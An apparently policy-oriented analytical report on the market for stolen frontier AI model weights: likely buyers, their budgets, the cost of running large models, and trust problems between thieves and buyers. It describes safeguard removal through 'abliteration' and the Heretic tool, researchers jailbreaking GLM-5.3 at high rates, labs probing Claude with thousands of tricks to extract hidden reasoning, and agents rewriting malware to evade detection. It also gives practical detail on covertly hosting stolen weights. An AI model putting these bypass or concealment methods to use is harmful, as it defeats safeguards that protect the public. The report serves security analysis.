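Results vary more on individual tests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 trailed both on a test of building exploits, which is closer to what an attacker needs.

The estimates in the table probably understate what a buyer would gain from stolen weights. They compare open-weight models with publicly available closed ones, but a thief inside a developer's network might take a newer model. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Mozilla points out that Fable 5's scores come from the customer version, whose safeguards pass some requests to another model. Someone running the weights directly would not have requests diverted this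 way. Open-weight models also tend to compare better with closed ones on public tests than on private tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests made some time after January 2025, found a gap of 4–6 months on the public tests and 8–10 months on the private ones.

### States behind the frontier

An intelligence service could use a private copy of a frontier model to break into networks, sort through intercepted messages or help with weapons research. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, and rewrote any detected malware until it evaded them again. But the group was using Claude on Anthropic's machines, so the company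 could study its tools and targets and cut off its access.

Some states have leaked secrets to Anthropic without choosing to use an American model. The company says that Moonshot and another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. One user, whom Anthropic believes to be linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a person. Another sent working passwords for a Russian government database. Incidents like these give governments a strong reason to run models on their own machines, but they can do that with an open-weight model instead of buying a stolen one.

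Banerjee suggests that a state might pay $100 million or more for frontier weights, then gives three reasons to doubt it. If open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, the stolen model adds little. A state such as Russia lacks the chips and scale to match OpenAI's prices, so it could not earn the money back by selling access to the model. And the buyer would learn little from the weights about how to build the next model. Banerjee wrote the post in little more than an hour and does not explain the $100 million figure, so it is better read as a high guess than as an estimate. The US National Security Agency's 2013 budget for buying exploits was about a quarter of that sum.

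He also assumes that only countries in the race to build the most advanced AI would buy. But China, the main country behind the United States in that race, has less to gain from a stolen model than other states do, because its own companies make the best open-weight models. Those other states are less able to use a stolen model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. An intelligence service can still do a lot with one copy on a modest number of machines, but it would have no reason to pay as much as a country that could run thousands of copies.

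A capable state could steal the weights itself instead of buying them. RAND estimates that a standard operation by a leading institution costs up to $10 million and a top-priority one up to $1 billion. A state that could succeed with a standard operation has little reason to pay a thief much more than $10 million, but one that would need a top-priority operation, or could not break in at all, might consider tens of millions a bargain.

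States have less to fear from prosecution than other buyers do, but exposure could still bring sanctions or retaliation. The risk is fairly small if the state keeps the model on its own network. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish a stolen model, because revealing the theft would harm its diplomatic relations.

### Models with no free substitute

The argument that free models are nearly as good doesn't apply to a model that is well ahead of them in some valuable ability, or that its developer hasn't released. Banerjee sees decent value in stealing an unreleased model if it speeds up AI research, and imagines one that makes its developer's research five times faster. A country that was behind could run the stolen model in its own laboratories and might overtake the leader. The gain would come from the models the country built next, so it would matter less that the stolen one soon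 went out of date.

Hacking ability can make a model just as hard to replace. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, no open-weight model could do what it did, and a free equivalent took about five months to appear. In late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits without human help. The researchers used simple tricks to get past its safeguards in 64–100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but they cite a US government assessment that also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

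A five-month lead could have been worth a great deal to a buyer. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with access to Mythos used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. A state with a stolen copy could have searched the same software and attacked before the makers issued fixes. Brokers offer $5–7 million for a chain of exploits against an iPhone, so a few chains of that quality would have justified paying millions for the weights. But the buyer would have had to work quickly, because defenders were using the same model to look for the same flaws.

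Commentators disagree about how much power a leaked Mythos would have given anyone. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks this was exaggerated. He had argued that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights, cyberattacks would have increased sooner but would not have become a different kind of threat. As evidence, he noted that little seemed to have changed more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. After a wave of critical flaws came to light in October, Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted to being nervous about it.

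But Lambert and Wiblin were arguing about harm to society, and a buyer can profit from a model that leaves most of society unharmed. If Lambert is right, the buyer would have been paying for a few months' head start, which some intelligence services would still want. AISI also warns that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in closed models' hacking ability, so the next Mythos could stay ahead for more or less than five months.

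A seller would find it harder to prove the worth of an unreleased model, because it has no public test scores. Only a thief who got into the developer's own systems could offer such a model.

### Rival AI companies

A rival developer could run the stolen model as a service, retrain it, or train its own model on the stolen model's answers, which is called distillation. According to the accusations made in September 2026, Chinese companies already distill models on an enormous scale without having the weights.

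Anthropic says it has disrupted campaigns by seven China-based labs since February. The largest, which it attributes to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, including nearly 3 million on the busiest day. Anthropic counted over 23 million exchanges by Moonshot in the same three months and 12.1 million by DeepSeek in two weeks of July. The labs mostly reached Claude through resellers that open accounts with false identities, stolen cards and keys. Some labs also bought conversations that resellers had saved without their customers' knowledge.

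In a joint advisory that month, three US agencies made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the agencies consider distillation a critical part of China's industrial policy on AI.

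China rejects the accusations. Its embassy called a similar White House claim in April "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September, China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). Anthropic's figures come from its own records, and it has a commercial interest in the matter. But it describes the accounts and methods in detail, and the US government has publicly made the same charge against most of the same companies.

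If the accusations are even roughly true, these companies badly want the capabilities of frontier models and can get much of them without stealing the weights. Their spending gives a rough idea of what the weights would be worth to them. Nobody has published what Alibaba's campaign cost. If the average exchange cost between one and ten cents at official prices, 151 million exchanges would come to $1.5–15 million, though discounts or stolen keys would have lowered the actual cost. A company with the weights could generate as many exchanges as its machines allowed, and the developer could not ban it.

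A lab that bought Claude's weights would also see everything the model wrote, including the reasoning trace in which it works through a problem before answering. These traces are especially useful for training other models, and Anthropic partly hides them. One lab without the weights tried more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different trick, to find out which would reveal the traces, but most failed.

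Distillation has other limits. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, wrote in April that distilled copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also argued that companies relying on distillation would struggle as developers got better at detecting it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Distillation also requires access to the model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos, which is closed to the public, so a company that wanted Mythos's abilities might have to get the weights or wait.

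Companies that distil a closed model and publish the result with open weights also lower the price of stolen weights for everybody else. Anthropic says a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in hacking or biology even if the exchanges it was trained on contained little about either. The closed model's safeguards don't carry over.

A large AI company could easily afford several million dollars, so the main obstacle is the risk of discovery, as it is for buyers of stolen source code. If a company built on the stolen model and published the resulting weights, anyone could compare them with the original's. The labs accused of distillation evidently accept some legal risk if the accusations are true, but they can say that they only used a service or bought data from a supplier. They would have no such excuse for having another company's weights.

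### Operators, gangs and individuals

Criminals who want a model that doesn't refuse requests can download one. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that someone has removed their safeguards. Abliteration relies on a 2024 discovery by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internal machinery can determine whether it refuses a request. Disabling that part makes the model much more likely to comply. A free tool called Heretic strips safeguards from mainstream models.

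Some of these models are recent and capable. One user offers an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 and a version of GLM-5.3 that the user claims refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face took down a third model that the same user had advertised for offensive hacking, but left others up.

The free models can do real damage. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.3 was given security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model used them to build attacks that could read any file on a website visitor's computer, and each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. A criminal would still have to lure victims to the website before they received the update. A seller of stolen weights would have to persuade criminals that the stolen model was enough better than the free ones to be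 worth a lot of money.

Operators who rent models to criminals have the strongest reason to buy stolen weights. They already have customers, and a stolen frontier model would let them offer something their competitors don't have. Their income limits what they could pay, though. Okta's researchers observed nearly 900 active users at the reseller Poison Claude. A service of that size that charged Jet Night's $60 a month would take in about $650,000 a year before paying for any machines. An operator might therefore risk tens of thousands of dollars on the weights, or a few hundred thousand if it expected to grow quickly.

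Free models also compete on running costs. At official prices, one of AISI's long hacking tests cost about $85 with the Claude models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The operator of a service that uses stolen weights also faces the greatest risk of discovery, because the developer could subscribe under a false name and test whether the model was its own.

Some ransomware and extortion gangs have more money and could pay $1 million out of a few large ransoms, but they have less need for a private model. Anthropic describes suspected members of the ShinyHunters collective who stole a victim's AI key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another break-in, the attackers went from one stolen access token to complete control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. They used an ordinary Claude model, and faster AI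 would not have saved them much time.

A gang's wealth is also a poor measure of whether it could use the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* treats money, technical skill and organisation as separate attributes of an attacker, and a gang can have money without the other two. A gang that hires access brokers to avoid doing its own break-ins is also unlikely to want to run a data centre.

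Fraud groups need a lot of text but not a particularly capable model. Anthropic found that a Chinese studio had used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks of April 2026. The studio reached Claude through resellers and used a small model from another company to suggest short replies. Losing its Claude accounts was a nuisance, but an open-weight model could probably have taken over the conversations. A group like this might pay a few thousand dollars for weights, but it would probably do better to spend the money on access to a hosted model.

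Individual buyers would mostly be hobbyists, researchers, and people who want privacy or a model without restrictions. Few could pay more than a few thousand dollars, and fewer own machines that could run the model. They may fear prosecution less than companies do, since a private copy is hard to detect, but they can also wait for someone to leak the model for free.

### Would the rich buyers use a criminal market?

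Only states and AI companies seem able to pay millions of dollars. They probably wouldn't pay much more than the low millions for a model the public can already use, because they can get much of the same ability through distillation and open-weight models. A state could plausibly pay tens of millions for a model as far ahead in hacking as Mythos was in April. Banerjee's $100 million figure makes sense only if the model is unreleased and greatly speeds up research, and the buyer has enough computing power to exploit it.

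These buyers have little reason to look on a criminal forum. A company that wants a competitor's secrets can recruit someone who knows them. According to Axios, US prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January, of sharing stolen AI secrets with two Chinese companies. FulcrumSec's claim of Chinese interest in Novo Nordisk's models, if true, suggests that some companies deal with extortion gangs, but no such buyer is publicly known.

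States already buy attack tools through brokers such as Operation Zero, so a thief with an introduction to a broker could reach a government without advertising. A government that knew which model it wanted could also pay a gang or an employee in advance to steal the weights, which would then never be offered to anyone else.

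## How far does the cost of computing limit the number of buyers?

A gang with $1 million to spend on stolen weights would also need machines to run them. A model near the frontier needs at least eight to sixteen of the best accelerators, which cost tens of thousands of dollars a month to rent. Few individuals could afford to run such a model all day, but many could afford a few hours, which is enough for some dangerous uses.

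### How much memory a model needs

An accelerator works fast only on data in its own memory, so the chips that share a model must have enough memory between them to hold all of it. The rule is:

memory needed = number of weights × bytes per weight + room for the text

The second part comes from storing intermediate results for every word of a conversation, so that the software doesn't have to compute them again. This part grows with the length of the text and the number of users.

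A model with a trillion weights at one byte each needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory for the weights alone. Eight of Nvidia's H200 accelerators have 1,128 gigabytes in total (141 each), which leaves only 16 gigabytes per chip for the text and the software, too little for long documents. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot, is about this size, and the *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* gives 16 H200s as the smallest set-up for texts of up to 128,000 tokens (nearly 100,000 words). Storing each weight in half a byte (four bits) roughly halves the memory needed. Lushbinary's *Self-Host Kimi K2.6* (2026) says that a later version of the model comes in this form and runs twice as fast.

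Developers of closed models don't publish their sizes, so the best stand-ins are the largest open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, mostly stored in four bits each. At four bits per weight, the file would be 1.4 terabytes, but Hyperstack, which rents out accelerators, measured it at 1.56 terabytes. The file is larger because the format adds some extra numbers and parts of the model are less compressed. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) gives the same file size for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in early December.

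vLLM is a free program for running large models, and its *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) lists the hardware that K3 requires. The model barely fits on a machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. It needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200s, because eight of those have a little less memory than the file alone takes up. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* describes set-ups with more chips, and the hosting company Northflank reports that Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more for a production service.

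| Set-up for Kimi K3 | Accelerators | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum on B300 | 8 | vLLM |
| Minimum on B200 | 16 | vLLM |
| Nvidia's set-up on GB200 | 16 | NVIDIA |
| Nvidia's set-up on H200 | 32 | NVIDIA |
| Moonshot's recommendation for a production service | 64 or more | Northflank |

A stolen closed model could need more or fewer chips than these, and it would probably be harder to set up. K3's design differs from that of most models, so vLLM's developers had to change how their program stores intermediate results and write new code for several steps of the calculation. They had this ready on the day Moonshot released the weights. If a stolen model had an unfamiliar design, nobody would do this work in public, so the buyer would have to do it, probably with the help of an AI coding tool.

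### What the machines cost

The monthly cost is the number of accelerators times the hourly rent times 730, the average number of hours in a month. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rent on 28 November at $10.85 an hour for a B300 and $9.52 for a B200. At those prices, 8 B300s cost about $63,000 a month, 16 B200s about $111,000, and 64 B300s about $507,000.

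A buyer could pay less. Hyperstack ran K3 for $64 an hour on "spot" machines, which are cheaper because the provider can take them back at short notice. In Spheron's *Kimi-K3 GPU Requirements*, the cheapest rental with enough memory costs $41.76 an hour, or about $30,000 a month. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* lists single B300s from $3.51 an hour, but eight chips from different owners can't run one large model well, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Customers may also pay less than the list price. For the older H100, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a typical advertised price of $3.53 an hour in mid-October, compared with $2.74 in an index of actual deals. A reasonable range for the smallest set-up is therefore $30,000 to $63,000 a month, or about $370,000 to $760,000 a year.

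Even buyers who could afford accelerators haven't always been able to get them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that accelerators were expensive and almost unavailable in early 2026. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. A thief selling weights in the spring would have found fewer buyers able to run them than one selling in December.

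No published figures show what criminals or intelligence services could spend on running a model. The budgets RAND assigns to its classes of attackers, set out at the start of this reference, are for breaking into networks, but they give a rough idea of how much these groups could spend.

| Buyer | Assumed budget | What it pays for at $87 an hour per machine |
|---|---|---|
| Lone criminal | $1,000–10,000 | One eight-chip machine for 12 hours to 5 days |
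| Ransomware group | $1 million | One machine for about 16 months |
| State, standard operation | $10 million | About 13 machines for a year |
| State, top-priority operation | $1 billion | About 1,300 machines for a year |

The table overstates how much computing the buyers could afford, because the same money would also have to pay for the weights. A gang that spent $900,000 of its $1 million on the file could run one machine for only seven weeks. For an ordinary technology company, $760,000 a year is roughly the cost of a few software engineers, so if it decided against buying stolen weights, it would probably be for legal reasons.

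### A few dozen questions or a thousand agents

Someone who wants a few dozen answers could rent a machine for a few hours rather than a month. vLLM's developers measured K3 at 118 tokens a second for a single user on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. An eight-chip machine running at half that speed would generate about 212,000 tokens in an hour, enough for about forty answers of 5,000 tokens each. Copying the weights onto the machine over a one-gigabit connection would take another three and a half hours, so the whole session would last about four and a half hours and cost less than $400.

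Nearly anyone who could pay for the weights could also afford this much computing. It would be enough to produce instructions for making a weapon and some help when a step in the laboratory went wrong. An attacker who wants a single exploit may need more, but probably not much more, since GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each in computing. The price of the weights and the difficulty of finding a seller would keep out far more of these buyers than the cost of renting the machines.

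Running many agents continuously would cost much more. If one eight-chip machine can keep 50 agents busy, a thousand agents would need 20 machines and cost almost $1.3 million a month. The real number of agents per machine could be much higher or lower, depending on how much text each agent has to keep in memory. Anyone who wanted to attack thousands of networks at once, or search much of the world's software for flaws before the makers fixed them, would face bills of this size, as would a laboratory that wanted the model to do AI research. A state that bought a model with a five-month lead in hacking would also have to rent many machines immediately, or the lead would be gone before the state had searched much software.

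The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that the largest models mainly help well-resourced attackers, an argument that rests on uses like these. Z.ai, one of the two organisations behind the framework, publishes such models and so has an interest in believing this. But rental prices support the argument for anyone who wants to run a frontier model around the clock.

On the other hand, the worst uses may need very few answers from the model. A single exploit can open many thousands of devices, and the attacker needs the model only to build it. Heavy use might also pay for itself. Each agent in the example above costs about $1,300 a month, so if each brought in more than that from fraud or extortion, a gang could start with one machine and use the profits to add others. Nobody has shown that criminal agents earn this much, and a gang could try this more cheaply with stolen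 accounts.

High computing costs limit how much a buyer can do with a model more than they limit how many people can use it. They are a real obstacle for a poor buyer who must run the model at high volume to earn back the purchase price, such as a fraudster, but a minor one for a buyer with a specific target.

### Harms that a few old chips can support

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimates how much computing a criminal or propagandist would need for several kinds of AI-assisted harm. Puri, who works at RAND, started from real cases, including an automated disinformation campaign about Brexit and a business email scam that cost companies millions of dollars. He broke each campaign into steps, such as writing a post, making a picture or cloning a voice, and measured how much computing each step took on an Nvidia V100, an accelerator from 2017. Because the length of the messages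 and the size of the model needed are uncertain, he ran the calculation many times with different assumptions.

One V100 or a high-end Apple computer could have handled much of the estimated range for every campaign. Ten V100s would have exceeded even the upper estimates for all of them, and Puri notes that such a cluster cost only thousands of dollars on eBay. At GPUTable's lowest rent of 5.3 cents an hour each, ten V100s would cost about $390 a month, less than 1% of the rent for eight B300s.

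Every model in the simulation had fewer than 30 billion weights, about a hundredth as many as K3. Puri acknowledges that no one has fully proved that models this small can carry out the campaigns well, but he cites experiments in which they nearly matched or outdid people. In one, a model with seven billion weights was more politically persuasive than a human control group. In others, people recognised fake faces and voices only about 60% of the time, a little better than guessing.

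The study is good evidence that the cost of computing won't prevent disinformation, voice-cloning fraud or sexual extortion with faked pictures. It also suggests that people who do these things have little reason to buy a frontier model, since a free one that runs on old chips may be good enough. The buyers who most need frontier weights want them for harder work, such as finding zero-day flaws, which Puri did not simulate.

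### Why most people would rather rent answers

Running a large model for one person wastes most of the chips' computing capacity, because fetching the model's weights from memory takes much longer than the arithmetic. For each token it generates, K3 uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights, so the chips have to fetch roughly 52 gigabytes from memory. If the chips process several users' requests together, which is called batching, they can fetch a set of weights once and use it for everyone.

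The saving is smaller with only a few users for a model like K3, because it is divided into many specialised parts called experts, and each token passes through only 16 of 896. Two users' tokens will mostly need different experts. With hundreds of users, each expert has several tokens to process whenever the chips fetch it, which is one reason developers recommend such large clusters. vLLM's developers describe a trade-off between speed for each user and total output, so an operator who wants the cheapest answers has to make customers wait a little longer.

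Each token costs far more when the chips serve one user than when they serve many. At the B300's rental price, the 16 chips in vLLM's test would cost about $174 an hour and generate about 425,000 tokens in that time for a single user, or about $410 per million tokens. If they served 100 people at 50 tokens a second each, a million tokens would cost less than $10. The developers also tripled the single user's speed, to 370 tokens a second, by having a small model draft several words at a time for the large one to check. That would still cost $130 per million tokens, and someone has to train the small model to match the large one. Inferact, a company that works on vLLM, did this for K3 and gave the result away.

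Most people who want to use a stolen model would therefore do better to pay somebody who already runs it. If 1,000 subscribers shared one eight-chip machine, each would pay only $63 a month towards the rent, provided that most of them were idle at any moment. Criminals already buy AI this way when they subscribe to services built on stolen accounts. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the average underground price of such accounts more than doubled in 2026, so demand is evidently strong. But these customers want a model's answers, and a single holder of the weights could supply hundreds of them without giving any of them the file.

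Buyers who want secrecy or plan to retrain the model still need their own copy, and they have to pay for machines that sit idle part of the time.

### Ways round the limit

The simplest way for a buyer to reduce the hardware needed is to compress the model. Rounding every weight to four bits shrinks a stolen file with two bytes per weight to about a quarter of its size. A trillion-weight model would then fit on eight H200s with more than half of the memory to spare. Rounding makes the model somewhat less accurate, and more so as the buyer removes more bits. The loss is smallest when the developer has trained the model to work in four bits, as Moonshot did with K3. But such a model already has most of the savings from compression, so the buyer can't shrink it much further without noticeable damage. A buyer could also train a smaller model on the large one's answers, which takes more computing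 at the start and loses some ability.

Patient buyers can do without accelerators. An ordinary server with well over 1.5 terabytes of memory can run K3 very slowly. Featherless, a company that hosts open-weight models, calculates that it could produce at most about 11 tokens a second, which the company considers fine for work that can run overnight but useless for an agent. Even at 5 tokens a second, a server would write 144,000 tokens in eight hours, enough for nearly thirty long answers. The buyer would have to find a server with that much memory, but nobody else would need to know what was on it.

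Renting accelerators is faster but leaves a record. Cloud companies usually want a payment card and sometimes proof of identity, and large ones limit how many accelerators a new customer can use. These checks vary widely among the more than 35 providers that GPUTable follows, and they have to stop people who are used to buying false identities and stolen cards. Providers also can't easily recognise criminals by how much computing they use. Puri found that ordinary work, such as predicting protein shapes or training a recommendation system, took more computing than any of the harmful campaigns he studied. An order for eight B300s is larger, but thousands of legitimate companies place similar orders.

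The third way is to use someone else's machines without permission. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that Google found a suspected Chinese espionage group, which it calls UNC6508, installing open-weight models in cloud systems the group had broken into. This hid the group's requests from the companies that sell AI services. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) adds that the group has targeted academic, medical and military research in North America since 2023 and remained in some networks for more than a year. Research institutions already use a lot of computing, so an extra model may not stand out.

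John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told the *Financial Times* that both criminal and state-backed groups put their own models on companies' hijacked servers, much as others have long used them to mine cryptocurrency. According to IT之家's summary of the interview, he thinks this is a particularly good time to do so. Many companies have only just started using AI and don't know how much computing to expect, so a sudden increase looks normal to them. Microsoft (2026) investigated attacks on three kinds of AI software and found that the intruders were trying to make money from the computing power as well as steal passwords.

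An intruder with the right credentials can also order new machines. In April, somebody used an access token that a victim had left exposed on GitHub to start powerful GPU machines at the victim's expense. Mitchell reports that the intruder then asked the cloud company for a higher limit on accelerators to keep the AI work going. The request would have been an obvious warning to anyone checking, but a request from a real customer's account gets less scrutiny than one from a stranger. According to Sugue, some thefts of AI access have cost $100,000 a day. That would rent 48 of the eight-B300 machines, so a stolen cloud account could in principle run a frontier model on a large scale until someone noticed the charges.

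Other machines are open to anybody who finds them. Sysdig cites a count of roughly 175,000 servers in more than 130 countries that run models with Ollama, a popular program that doesn't ask for a password by default. In June 2026, Sysdig caught an attacker using such servers to direct an automated hacking tool. Most of these machines are probably far too small to run a frontier model, and few hackers know how to combine enough of them to do so.

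Hijacked machines suit stolen weights less well than open weights. UNC6508 lost nothing if a victim discovered its open-weight model, because it could download another copy. But a buyer who had paid millions for secret weights would be putting the whole file on a server where the victim, an investigator or another intruder could copy it. The developer might then learn of the theft and recognise its model. A buyer who wants to keep the weights secret therefore has good reason to pay for private machines, and hijacking better suits a gang that got the file cheaply.

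### How fast the limit is falling

Puri also measured how quickly small models are improving. Using test results for more than 5,000 open models from Hugging Face, he found that the model size needed to average 35% on six tests fell about tenfold in a year. Puri notes that the tests are an imperfect guide because developers can tune a model to do well on them. The results are also rather old, since the latest Llama model he followed is from December 2024 and the best model in the collection scored only 52%.

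Prices have also fallen quickly. In *Who Captures the Value If AI Inference Becomes Cheap?*, lesbarclays cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that the cheapest good option cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, with GPT-4, and 14 cents in August 2025, with GPT-5 Nano. The post also reports Nvidia's claim that software updates alone cut the cost of running open models on its B200 chip fivefold in two months. Someone holding stolen weights could use some of these improvements, especially those in public software.

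However, answers can get cheaper without the machines getting cheaper. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) shows that token prices and GPU rents moved in opposite directions in 2026. Most of the fall in the cost of a given ability comes from new, smaller models replacing large ones, which doesn't help the owner of a stolen model. The owner can compress the model once or twice, and newer chips hold more (a B300 has about twice the memory of an H200), but the cost of running it is very unlikely to fall tenfold in a year.

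Leading models are also growing. Between Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 and K3 in July, Moonshot's largest model grew from one trillion weights to 2.8 trillion, and the number used for each token rose from 32 billion to 104 billion. If closed models are growing similarly, each new one will need more machines to run than the last, and better chips will offset only part of the increase.

The falling cost of AI will therefore do more to reduce the value of stolen weights than to increase the number of people who can run them. If Puri's rate roughly holds, someone who can't afford eight B300s today will be able to run a free model of similar ability on a single chip in about a year. Unless they need the answers now, waiting is cheaper than buying a stolen file.

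## Could a buyer and a seller of stolen weights trust each other?

A buyer who has found the machines to run the model still has to send money to a thief, and neither can go to court if the other cheats. The buyer might receive a free model passed off as the stolen one, or nothing at all. The thief might hand over the file and never get paid, or find out the customer is a police officer. Criminals have ways of handling these risks, but they work better for a stolen password than for a single file worth millions.

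### What a seller can show before payment

Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) describes a basic difficulty with selling information. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they see it, but once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. A patent lets an inventor reveal an invention and still charge for its use, but a thief has no such protection.

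Arrow's paradox applies fully to training methods, which a thief may have taken along with the weights, because explaining a method to a buyer gives it away. The paradox mostly doesn't apply to the weights, because the seller can run the model and let the buyer question it without handing over the file. A few hundred answers give away very little of the model's capability, whereas the Chinese labs accused of distillation collected millions.

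Good answers to a buyer's test questions don't prove that the seller has the weights. If the developer sells access to the model, the seller can pass the questions on to the developer's service for a few cents each. A careful buyer would therefore ask for something an ordinary customer of the service couldn't do, such as retraining the model overnight on a long list of invented facts, and then test whether the model had learned them. This test isn't conclusive either, because the seller could put the facts in instructions hidden from the buyer, and some developers let customers retrain certain models.

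An unreleased model is easier to authenticate in this respect, since the seller has no public service to pass the buyer's questions to. However, the people who got into Mythos in April could have given a convincing demonstration without having the weights.

The buyer could also insist that the model run on a machine with no connection to the developer. If the seller controls the machine, the buyer can't be sure it is cut off, and if the buyer controls it, the buyer can copy the weights. Some recent accelerators can keep data encrypted while proving to a remote user which software they are running. This might solve the problem in principle. An intelligence service could probably set this up, but most criminals could not.

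A sample of stolen weights helps a buyer less than a sample of stolen source code. A programmer can read a few pages of code and judge whether they look real, but part of a model is only numbers, which do nothing without the rest. An expert could check that the numbers didn't come from a known open-weight model, but random numbers in a plausible pattern might pass that check.

### How fakes lower the price of real weights

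George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars explains what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Buyers offer a price that reflects the average car, so people with good cars keep them. The average then gets worse, and buyers offer even less.

*Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), by the Microsoft researchers Herley and Florêncio, works through an extreme case. In dollar terms, suppose owners value their cars at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $10,000, and a buyer values each car at 1.5 times what its owner does. At a price of $6,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $6,000 will sell. Those cars are worth $3,000 on average to their owners and $4,500 to a buyer, who therefore won't pay $6,000. The same happens at any price p, since the average car on offer is worth only 3p/4 to the buyer. So no cars are sold, even though every car is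 worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

A buyer of stolen weights would mainly be uncertain whether the file is real. A buyer who values the weights at $1 million but thinks only one offer in ten is genuine should pay at most $100,000. The owner of a good used car would refuse a tenth of its value, but a thief can sell a copy of the weights and still have the file. A thief with no machines to run the model may well accept $100,000 if the risk of arrest seems small. Fakes would therefore probably lower the price of real weights more than they would prevent sales, though a thief with a more profitable use for the file would probably not sell.

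Herley and Florêncio argued that open criminal markets had the same problem as Akerlof's used cars. They looked at earlier studies of chat channels where people traded stolen card numbers. Sellers asked between 50 cents and $12 for a number that might yield $350 in fraud. If the numbers were good and easy to turn into money, sellers would have had no reason to part with them so cheaply. On one channel, 22% of the numbers posted failed a simple arithmetic check that every real card number passes. None of the studies had documented a completed sale.

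The price was low partly because banks stop much of the fraud, and partly because of "rippers", traders who take the money and don't deliver. In Herley and Florêncio's illustration, banks stop 90% of the fraud, which leaves a good number worth $35, but it sells for $3.50. If buyers insist on doubling their money on average, four out of five sellers must be rippers. Herley and Florêncio call the loss to rippers a tax on every deal, and conclude that skilled criminals avoid it by dealing with partners they already know. That leaves the open market to newcomers, cheats, and people whose goods are easy to get but hard to make money from.

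Weights are very hard to get, but a thief without the computers to run them would also find it hard to make money from them. A low price is therefore weaker evidence of a fake than it is for card numbers. Mistral's code was offered for sale at $25,000, and the company confirmed a break-in.

### Free models sold as hacking AI

The closest existing market to one in stolen models is the trade in chatbots for criminals, where sellers often lie about their products. The security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University, both Russian, studied the leaked source code of a service advertised as a hacking AI. Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that the service ran on an ordinary open-weight Mistral model instructed to play an AI without restrictions. The model based its answers on public articles about cybersecurity. The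 seller also advertised automatic network scanning and viruses that keep changing their form, but neither feature existed.

More than 4,000 people registered with the service and about 200 paid. The researchers found that sellers charged $60 to $700 for access to similar products. If each customer paid once and within that range, the service took in between $12,000 and $140,000. CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) gives a lower price of $20–50 for an ordinary subscription. Some of those who registered may have suspected fraud, and others probably only wanted a free look.

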